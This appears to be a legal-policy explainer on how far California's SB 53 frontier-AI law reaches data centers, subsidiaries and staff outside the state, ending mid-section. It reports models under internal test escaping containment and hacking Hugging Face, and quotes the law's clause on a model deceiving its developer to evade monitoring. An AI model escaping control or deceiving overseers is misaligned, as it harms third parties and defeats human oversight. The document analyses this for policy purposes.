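# What California's AI rules can reach when a developer's computers and subsidiaries are elsewhere

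## Background: what California requires and why location matters

Several of the companies that build the most powerful AI models have their headquarters in California, and since January 2026 a state law has required them to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. Much of the work that the law concerns happens elsewhere. For example, an engineer in San Francisco might start a training run, the weeks-long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, on processors in a Texas data center. The company then offers the finished model over the internet, and most of its users live outside both states, in places such as Ohio, Germany and Japan. Whether California's law applies to that training run depends partly on which of these locations is legally relevant.

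The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its Senate bill number. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

### Where a developer is

People speak of a "California AI company" as though a company had one address. For legal purposes it can have at least six:

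- Headquarters: the place from which senior managers run the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have theirs in San Francisco.
- Place of incorporation: the state or country under whose law the founders created the company. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware without keeping an office there.
- Staff: the places where engineers design, start and watch over a training run. A team may work from several cities, or from home.
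- Compute: the processors, and the work they do. The state or country where the data center physically stands is the host state. The developer may own the building or rent capacity from another company.
- Subsidiaries: separate companies under the same parent, such as Google DeepMind in London, with offices and employees of their own.
- Users: the places where people and businesses use the finished model.

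A developer can move its next training run to another state much more easily than its headquarters, because moving the run requires finding computing capacity there but not relocating employees. A rule that depended on where the processors are would therefore be fairly easy to avoid.

SB 53 places duties on developers but none on data center owners as such. Its definitions do not mention where training happens, which leaves room for argument about work done outside California. An earlier and much stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model on their machines, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that legislators received before the final votes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

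### Whom SB 53 covers

The definitions in SB 53 build on one another, and most cases depend on the numbers in them. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. One processor sustaining 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and a hundred thousand of them would take about twelve days. Computing on that scale requires very large data centers, which developers build where they can get land and power.

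A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. It is enough that the developer intends to use that much computing power. The company in the example would thus become a frontier developer when its engineer starts the run, weeks before there is a finished model. (The definition is less helpful where two related companies share the work, since it does not spell out which of them did the training.)

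A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. The text does not limit the total to revenue from AI or from California.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the computing threshold or arrange their operations to stay under the revenue threshold. The affiliate clause makes the revenue threshold harder to avoid, because a small laboratory must count its parent company's revenue too. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to using company size at all. They argued to the Assembly committee that small firms can also build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an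 example. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

### What covered developers must do

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

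| Duty | Who owes it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Write it, publish it online and follow it. Review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish it before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. |
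| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Send it to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. |
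| No false statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their framework. |

The safety framework is SB 53's most important requirement. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models inside the company. The developer can choose how cautious its framework is, but once the framework is published, failing to follow it violates state law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check what the companies claim.

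The training run in Texas does not itself trigger SB 53's transparency report. The report is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than mainly developing or evaluating it. A developer that keeps a model to itself does not have to produce the report, but it may still have the other duties, including the summaries of internal use, which the Assembly committee explained by saying that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. SB 53 does not require permission to begin training. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before training began, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists both among the provisions that legislators left out of SB 53.

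Incident reports have a narrower trigger than their name suggests. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training has set), alters them or takes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
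- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI made it public itself. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. In September the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the law's definition of reportable incidents. Both proposals concern the law's wording, and the incident would have fallen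 outside the disclosure rules even if every processor involved had been in California.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer must also produce transparency and incident reports, but the penalty clause does not apply to it. The Assembly committee noted that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company right at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it is hard to tell how much a long-running breach could cost.

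SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, through a separate chapter of the Labor Code. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities or their superiors, or punish them for doing so. These employees can sue without waiting for the Attorney General. Contractors are not covered because legislators removed them from the bill.

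### Three questions of legal power

Whether California can reach the training run in Texas depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the state may regulate this conduct at all, which lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe. It depends on what the statute covers and on how far the US Constitution lets one state regulate activity in another. The second is whether a California court has power over this particular defendant. This is personal jurisdiction, and it depends on the company's ties to the state, such as its headquarters or what it did there. The third is whether anyone can enforce the court's order, which depends on where the company keeps its money, property and people, and on whether courts elsewhere will help. A company headquartered in San Francisco would struggle to deny that California courts have power over it, or to put its assets out of their reach, so its best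 argument would probably be that the statute does not cover training in Texas or that the Constitution does not allow it to. A laboratory abroad with no office or property in California could raise that argument too, and could also dispute the court's power and wait to see whether anyone would enforce the judgment.

### The dispute over California's influence

Supporters of SB 53 see developers' California headquarters as an opportunity. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers by law, and the federal government had largely declined to act. Newsom (2025) wrote in his signing message that the state's position let it offer a blueprint for AI policy "beyond our borders". New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic backed the bill, but told the Assembly committee that it would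 ideally leave frontier safety to the federal government. It said that AI development would not wait for agreement in Washington.

The usual evidence for this influence is a count of companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) reports that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state and that more than half of global venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024 went to the Bay Area. These figures describe headquarters and funding, but do not show where the companies train their models.

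Critics object to the same concentration. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* argues that California's bills in practice subject every American technology company to one state's law unless Congress steps in. It also wrongly describes SB 53 as letting state agencies decide whether new AI products are safe. The Act gives no agency the power to approve or block a model, but the worry about one state's influence does not depend on that mistake. In the magazine Reason, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute says state policy stops being a laboratory experiment "once the fumes escape the hood". Another critic in the same article expects any comprehensive California rule to become the national standard because so many AI companies are headquartered there and the state's market is so large.

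Some critics seem to be saying that California governs the whole country, but Center for Data Innovation's *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) makes the opposite complaint. It argues that state regulators cannot compel developers beyond their borders or govern how people in other states use AI systems, and concludes that only federal regulation is enough.

The two complaints are compatible because they concern different kinds of power. If a company applies one safety framework to all its models, wherever it trains them, California gains influence in Texas without a court ruling. Companies may well do this, since keeping separate safety practices for each state would be awkward and expensive. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (April 2026) described this as likely, even with the White House trying to rein in state regulation.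 That influence lasts as long as companies find a single framework convenient. The limits of the state's legal power matter when a company refuses and argues that its data center in another state or its laboratory in another country is outside California's law.

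## Locate the computers and find out who owns them

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish the address of the data center where it trains its models, so anyone checking a claim that a training run took place outside California has to rely on announcements, securities filings, permits and satellite images. These sources usually show where the large computers are and often show who owns them. They seldom show which company is using a building in a given month, and almost never show which model it is training there.

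### What the evidence can prove

Company announcements usually give a site's partners and planned size, so they are better evidence of plans than of working computers. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reports a lease for a campus planned to have about ten times the power of the largest known AI data center. Most of that campus has presumably not been built yet.

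Securities filings are stronger evidence, since investors can sue over false statements in them. Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement called Form S-1 that gives its legal name, its state of incorporation and the address of its main offices. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the state of incorporation and an office address in San Francisco. The address includes a private mailbox number, so it is better evidence of the city than of the building where people work. Occasionally a filing also links a named model to a named site. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in early 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI, told investors that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee (quoted in Willison, 2026).

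Data centers normally need an air permit for their backup diesel generators, and gas turbines need one too. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute maps AI data centers, the applications often include the address, blueprints, number of buildings and owner's name. But an application shows what a company planned to build when it applied, and some local governments put nothing online.

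Satellite images show what the company has actually built. AI chips give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment sits outdoors, where analysts can count it. Epoch AI then estimates a site's size with this formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size, because they mistook one type of cooler for another. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

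Satellite images don't show whose model is running in a data center. Epoch AI warns that rental deals between developers and cloud companies are often secret, and it marks some of its entries as speculative, including the naming of Google DeepMind as the user in *Google Omaha*. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends images as an independent check on permits and company publications, since it does not consider those records reliable enough alone.

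A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, tests and limits, often gives the type of chip but not where the computers are.

### Where five developers have their computers

The table shows the situation in late 2026. The power figures are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. Cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50 percent, so a site with 946 MW of IT power may need 1.1 to 1.4 GW in total. One gigawatt is enough for a city the size of San Diego.

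| Developer | Headquarters | Main known sites | IT power | Who owns and runs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Stargate in Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | New Carlisle, Indiana; rented capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee | 1,037 MW at New Carlisle | Amazon at New Carlisle, SpaceXAI in Memphis |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Pryor, Oklahoma; Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW at Omaha; Pryor has about three times Omaha's computing capacity | Google |
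| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio; Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana | Below 473 MW at each | Meta is building Prometheus; a joint venture owns Hyperion and leases it to Meta |
| SpaceXAI | Starbase, Texas (SpaceX) | Colossus and Colossus 2 in Memphis | 946 MW at Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI |

The figure for Meta is an upper limit, because Epoch AI lists no Meta site among its five largest by power, and the fifth has 473 MW. Still, TechSpot cites an Epoch AI estimate of $18 billion in construction costs at Meta's Prometheus site. Epoch AI names Oracle as the owner of the Abilene site, but it took some of its information from Crusoe, a data center developer. By "owner" it may mean the company that owns the chips rather than the one that owns the building.

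A developer could train a frontier model at any of these sites, but that doesn't prove it did, because companies also use such data centers for experiments and for running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

Size does not narrow the search much either, because a developer could train a frontier model at many sites besides its largest. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.112 million H100s. At its theoretical peak, it would reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 13 hours. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, but even at a third of it the site would need less than two days. Google's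 Omaha site, with less than a fifth of the capacity, would need about nine days at a third of its own peak.

### Why the computers are outside California

Four of the five developers are based in California, but none of the sites in the table are there. None of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data is in the state, by either power or computing capacity. Epoch AI says American AI data centers are concentrated in Texas (14 sites), Ohio and Virginia (7 each), and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each). If those are the top five states by number of sites, California has at most four of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers worldwide, or about 4 percent. California's share of all US data center capacity could well be higher, because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and all sites that do ordinary computing.

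Developers build elsewhere mainly because of electricity, and speed seems to matter more to them than price. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. For a 1 GW site, then, a month's delay would cost $830 million to $1 billion in revenue. An extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost the same site at most about $88 million a year. California has some of the highest electricity prices in the country, so the difference could be many cents, but even a ten-cent gap would cost less over a year than the upper estimate for one month of delay. (Revenue is not profit, and Cleanview's estimate is a rough one.)

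This helps explain why developers have started to buy their own power plants. The grid could not supply Colossus 2 as soon as SpaceXAI wanted, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's deal to take over orders for more than 1.7 GW of generators from a Texas firm. The generators cost about $2 million per megawatt before fuel, or two to two and a half months of revenue on Cleanview's figures.

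Land is a smaller part of a data center's cost. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion in total, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, utility works and land together. Developers need large sites close to strong power lines and fiber-optic cables, and many of the new sites are in the Midwest and South.

But Texas has queues too. The state's grid operator had more than 233 GW of pending requests from large electricity users by mid-2026, according to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the law firm White & Case's account of recent Texas decisions. That is more than ten times the combined power capacity of the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list.

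### When the developer is a tenant

In the simplest case, the developer owns everything. SpaceX describes its business this way in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it credits its fast progress partly to owning the computers on which it trains Grok. In most arrangements, ownership is divided. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the power supply, the building, the chips and the computing service can each have a different owner. A developer may rent an empty building and install its own machines, or rent computing from a company that owns and runs the machines. Meta did the latter in March 2026, when it agreed to buy $12 billion of computing from the cloud company Nebius.

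Anthropic rents computers on a very large scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. SpaceX, a direct competitor, disclosed in a passage quoted by Willison that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2. If Anthropic, a Delaware company with offices in San Francisco, trains a model at Colossus 2, it will be using a Texas company's processors in Tennessee, with much of the electricity coming from Mississippi. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so an investigator's findings could be out of date within a few months.

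Special-purpose companies, which are created to hold a single project or asset, make the owner harder to recognize. They often keep the project's debts and legal liabilities separate from the parent's. In January 2026 Crusoe and a wind farm applied for permission to connect a planned 260 MW data center in Armstrong County, Texas, which Crusoe was developing with Google. Two months later Crusoe moved the data center's assets into Ensign Infrastructure LLC, which replaced Crusoe in the case. The final order lists the customer as Ensign, a name that doesn't identify Crusoe or Google.

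A data center known by the developer's name can have a separate owner. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of the joint venture developing its Hyperion data center. Meta kept the other 20 percent and would lease the finished buildings.

Chips can change owners in the same way. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor website's summary of press reports, describes a planned $36 billion loan to a special-purpose company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chips would reportedly go to data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed, so these locations are leads that still need to be checked.

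To find the developer, an investigator has to follow the contracts from the landowner to the owner of the building, then to the owner of the chips, then to the company that decides what the chips compute. Permits and land records cover the first two steps fairly well. The evidence for the rest is mostly in private agreements, which are disclosed when a company goes public or is involved in a court case.

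### When one run uses several sites

A developer can also spread a single training run over several data centers. In the usual method, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. At every step, the sites exchange and combine the corrections they have calculated, so the copies stay identical. With fast enough connections, the sites work as one very large computer.

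Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in multiple data centers. The company disclosed this in its 2023 technical report but did not name the sites or the states. Even in this documented case, the public record does not show where Google trained the model.

Training can also move between states over time. A developer might do the main training run in Texas, using 7 × 10^25 operations, and later fine-tune the model in Ohio, using another 5 × 10^25. The model would then exceed SB 53's threshold even though neither site did enough training to reach it alone, because fine-tuning counts toward the total. Splitting the work between states therefore doesn't help a developer stay under the limit. But it makes it harder to write a rule about models "trained in" a particular state, since lawmakers would have to decide how much of the training must happen there.

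Colossus 2 has its computers in Memphis, just north of the Tennessee-Mississippi border, and its main power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of it. Epoch AI places Colossus 2 in Memphis, but Tunguz, an investor, describes the two Colossus sites as being in Memphis and Mississippi. SpaceXAI has since begun building data center facilities in Southaven too, so a future run could use processors on both sides of the border. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, which makes sense for measuring computing capacity but doesn't determine which state's law applies.

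SpaceX also plans to put AI computers on satellites, starting as early as 2028. A run there would take place outside every state's territory.

### When the staff are in California

The people running a training job do not need to be near the processors. An engineer sends the code and settings over the internet to scheduling software at the data center, which assigns the work to thousands of servers. The team watches charts of the model's errors and of hardware failures. If something goes wrong, they can stop the run and restart it from the last saved copy. Technicians at the site replace broken parts, but they may not know which model they are helping to train.

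When a developer trains a model at a rented site, it may make most of the decisions in San Francisco while computers in Memphis or Abilene do nearly all the arithmetic. The distinction matters because starting a large enough training run can make a company a frontier developer under SB 53, and the company may start that run from California.

Public sources are weakest on this question because the best evidence would be login records, job logs and staff lists, which the developer and its cloud provider don't publish. A company's official headquarters is weak evidence of where its staff work. SpaceX gives Starbase, Texas, as its main office, but the same filing lists two of its own people at an address in Hawthorne, California. Employment records would be needed to show where the engineers who train Grok work.

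### What the host state can do

A data center's host state has power over it that California lacks. The data center needs local electricity, water and clean-air permits, and local authorities can restrict all three without knowing anything about the model inside.

Texas has used its control of electricity most directly. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, allows large customers to be ordered to switch to their own backup generators or use less power. According to the legislature's official analysis, customers on high-voltage lines must also install equipment that allows them to be cut off during firm load shed, the emergency blackouts that protect the rest of the network. The connection rules described by White & Case define a large customer as one that needs at least 75 MW, and every site in the table with a known power figure meets that threshold.

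The Armstrong County data center was the first test of the law's rules on sharing a power plant. Crusoe wanted to connect it directly to an existing 265.5 MW wind farm, where another data center of about the same size already had permission to connect. The grid operator asked for both data centers to shut down completely within 30 minutes in an emergency, a total cut of 525.5 MW. The companies replied that this counted the wind farm twice and warned that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data.

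The Public Utility Commission of Texas sided with the grid operator in July 2026. It reasoned that if only one data center shut down, the other would keep using the wind power that the grid needed. The commission treated the risk to the hardware as a commercial choice the companies had made to get a faster connection. The companies get no compensation for a shutdown. The conditions also bind any later owner of the site, so the companies could not avoid them by moving the assets into another special-purpose company. If a shutdown interrupted a training run, the developer would lose at least the work done since the last saved copy.

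Texas can also demand information. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers waiting for a grid connection. They must disclose their power supply, water use, funding and "ownership and controlling interests". The grid operator postponed the next stage of its connection process until the audit was complete. If the answers become public, they could fill some of the gaps in the permit records.

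Texas later approved standards that require data centers to stay connected during brief grid disturbances. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* quotes an industry representative who expects the standards to cost her members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Large power users also dispute the grid operator's authority to impose such rules on them and may sue.

A host state can also use its powers to help a developer. Mississippi let SpaceXAI install portable gas turbines in Southaven without air permits, on the basis that such equipment could run for up to a year without one. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports 18 turbines in summer 2025 and 57 in later court filings. Gaffney reports that state regulators had counted 69 by July 2026, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. The NAACP (2026), a civil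 rights organization, criticized the state for issuing an air permit in March that allowed dozens of turbines at the site.

In April the NAACP sued under the federal Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. It argued that the company was running a power plant without the required federal permits. The NAACP filed the case in northern Mississippi because, according to its complaint, the turbines causing the pollution were there.

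Mississippi and the federal government both sided with the company. The state argued that the lawsuit threatened its ability to regulate its environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. The Justice Department argued that cutting off Colossus 2's power would endanger AI innovation and national security. On October 30 the court refused to dismiss the case, a ruling that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has published. The judge accepted that the NAACP had the right to sue, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026). The refusal lets the case continue but does not order the company to turn anything off.

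Mississippi has been stricter about water. In November 2026, its regulators released details of penalties against SpaceXAI for starting construction in Southaven without water permits, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). The company had told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, about six times California's maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

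## Identify the company that owes the duty

A large AI group may own dozens of companies, and several can take part in one training run. One might employ the researchers, while another rents the computers and a third sells access to the finished model. SB 53 places its duties on a "person", which can be a company, rather than on the group as a whole, so anyone applying it has to work out which company is the frontier developer.

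The law has been in force for less than a year, and no court appears to have interpreted its definitions. The text clearly answers some questions about corporate groups, but lawyers can only predict how a judge would decide others.

### What the definitions settle

To be a frontier developer, a company must have "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and it must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on that model to pass the threshold. Both conditions concern what that particular company did or plans to do.

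In the text that AGORA reproduces, affiliates matter only for the $500 million revenue test. The duties fall on "a frontier developer" or "a large frontier developer", and neither they nor the penalty clause mentions affiliates. An affiliate's revenue can therefore make a frontier developer count as "large", but the affiliate does not have to write a safety framework or file reports just because its revenue was included in the total.

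The definition of an affiliate covers indirect control "through one or more intermediaries", so a parent that controls a laboratory through a holding company is still its affiliate. But SB 53 does not define control. A parent that owns all the shares clearly has control, while an investor with 30 percent of the shares and a board seat may not. If that investor has most of the combined revenue, whether it has control could determine whether the laboratory counts as large.

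### What it means to initiate training

Suppose a parent company's staff in California choose a model's design and tell a subsidiary in London to train it. The subsidiary's engineers then send the job to a data center in Texas. The subsidiary has trained the model, but the parent may have initiated the training.

On one reading, "initiated" only sets when the duties begin, which is when the training run starts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a frontier developer as someone who has trained, "or plans to train", a frontier model. The other half of the definition similarly covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" the computing power. On this reading, the parent's instructions would make no difference unless the parent was doing some of the training itself.

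But the text allows a broader reading, in which one company initiates the training and another carries it out. JD Supra's *The FCC's 2016 BBA Implementing Ruling* quotes a federal court that took "initiate" to mean "to begin or to set going". A parent company that orders a training run could fit that definition.

Telemarketing law has dealt with a similar problem, because companies often hire call centers to sell their products. In its *Declaratory Ruling* (2013), the Federal Communications Commission decided whether the company or the call center initiates the calls. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling on Actions of Third-Party Telemarketers*, a person initiates a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it, and signing a contract with a telemarketer is not enough. Faegre Drinker (2013) notes that the hiring company could still be liable under agency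 law, which makes one person answerable for what another does on their behalf.

Congress took a broader approach to commercial email. The federal anti-spam law defines "initiate" to include getting someone else to send the message, and more than one person can count as having initiated the same message (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019).

Neither rule binds a California court interpreting SB 53. But the comparison probably helps parent companies, because Congress wrote the broader meaning into the anti-spam law and California's legislature did not include it in SB 53. If a court followed the FCC, a parent that only approved the budget would not have initiated the training, but a parent whose own engineer submitted the job probably would have, even if the subsidiary was renting the computers. The outcome could therefore depend on job logs and employment contracts.

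The parent would also have to meet the condition on computing power. If it pays for the chips and decides what they compute, it has arguably used them, but that is harder to argue if it only gave advice.

More than one company may qualify as a model's developer, because the definition covers "a person who" trained a model or initiated its training and does not limit a model to one developer. If the parent initiated the run and the subsidiary carried it out, each would owe its own transparency and incident reports. They could probably share most of the work, since SB 53 accepts a transparency report that is part of a larger document, such as a model card. But each company would have to publish the report on its own website, and if both were large, the Attorney General could seek penalties from both.

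The companies in the following examples are invented, and each example assumes that California has the power to regulate them.

### Example 1: a laboratory with no revenue

A parent company had gross revenue of $300 billion last year. Its research subsidiary sells nothing outside the group. This year the subsidiary trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold.

The subsidiary is a frontier developer because it trained the model. It has no revenue of its own, but the revenue test includes its parent's $300 billion, which is 600 times the $500 million threshold. The text therefore leaves little room to dispute that the subsidiary is a large frontier developer and owes every duty in SB 53.

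The parent is not a frontier developer unless it also trained the model or initiated the training. If the subsidiary breaks its framework, the Attorney General would sue the subsidiary. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.0003 percent of the parent's revenue, but the subsidiary has no income and can pay only with money from the parent. If the parent stops funding it, the state would need a separate legal argument to make the parent pay.

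The split could also weaken protection for whistleblowers. If the parent employs the safety researchers who assess the subsidiary's model, SB 53's ban on retaliation might not apply to the parent, because it binds only "a frontier developer". California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would still protect the researchers.

The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, but the text does not specify whether a parent company's revenue still counts if it sold the laboratory in January.

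### Example 2: two companies share the training

Company A and Company B have the same parent company. Company A trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the threshold. Company B then uses another 0.5 × 10^26 operations to improve the model by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

0.9 × 10^26 + 0.5 × 10^26 = 1.4 × 10^26

The combined total, which is 40 percent above the threshold, probably counts. SB 53 adds later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" to the original run, and it does not require the same company to have made the earlier model. Company B could argue that "the developer" means a single company that does all the training, but then the law would not cover a very large model just because two companies had worked on it.

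It is harder to say which company is the frontier developer. The definition depends on how much computing power "the person" has used or intends to use. Company A used 0.9 × 10^26 operations and Company B used 0.5 × 10^26, so on a literal reading neither qualifies. The frontier model would then have no frontier developer, and nobody would owe the duties.

The state's best argument against Company B is that the definition refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model. Those include the rule that counts the original run, so Company A's 0.9 × 10^26 operations would count toward Company B's total. The Assembly committee's description also helps the state, because it refers to a person with "access to" enough computing power, and Company B may have access to the whole group's computers. But the word in the statute is "used", and a court would give that more weight than the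 committee's paraphrase.

Counting the earlier work would also affect companies outside the group. By the same logic, a start-up could become a frontier developer by taking a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuning it with 10^22, or 0.005 percent as much. Yet the Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as 3 × 10^25 operations on a model that the bill already covered. Company B used more than that, but Company A's model was too small for the bill to cover.

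The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies to treat SB 53 as a near-term priority if they substantially modify large models or work in partnership with the developers of such models. That is sensible advice for a client who wants to avoid a lawsuit, but it does not establish how a court would rule.

Company A has a stronger defense if it finished its model without knowing of Company B's plans. If the two companies planned both stages together, Company A arguably initiated the training of the larger model, though it would still dispute how much computing power it used itself.

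The parent may be the state's strongest target. If its staff planned both stages and ordered both subsidiaries to carry them out, the parent arguably initiated all of the training and intended to use the full 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A court would have to accept that ordering the work counts as initiating it, and that the subsidiaries' computing counts as the parent's.

### Example 3: one company trains and its sister releases

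Lab Co. trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and gives it to its sister company, Product Co., which sells access to the public. Product Co. does none of the training. Lab Co. is clearly a frontier developer, but it owes a transparency report only if it deploys the model.

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model only if it makes the model available to a "third party", a term the law does not define. If Product Co. is a third party, Lab Co. deploys the model by handing it over for Product Co. to use or sell. Lab Co. must then publish its report by the date of the handover, which may be months before the public release. If Product Co. is not a third party, the handover is not deployment, and Product Co. has no duty to publish a report when it later makes the model available to customers, because it isn't a frontier developer. On that reading, millions of people could be using the model without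 anyone having to publish a report on it.

The state could reply that if Product Co. is separate enough from Lab Co. to avoid being a frontier developer, it should also be separate enough to be a third party. The state could also argue that the customers are third parties and that Lab Co. makes the model available to them through Product Co. This second argument would be especially convincing if Lab Co. runs the model on its own servers and Product Co. only handles the sales.

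The argument about customers is probably safer for the state. If every sister company were a third party, a laboratory would have to publish a report whenever it let one use an unreleased model for ordinary programming work. Legislators seem to have wanted to keep that kind of information confidential, because the Assembly committee said that late amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements.

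The split affects other duties too. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to Lab Co., but Product Co. may do the advertising. Lab Co. has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If customers tell Product Co. first, a court might have to decide whether Lab Co. discovered the incident then or only when Product Co. passed on the report.

### When courts look past separate companies

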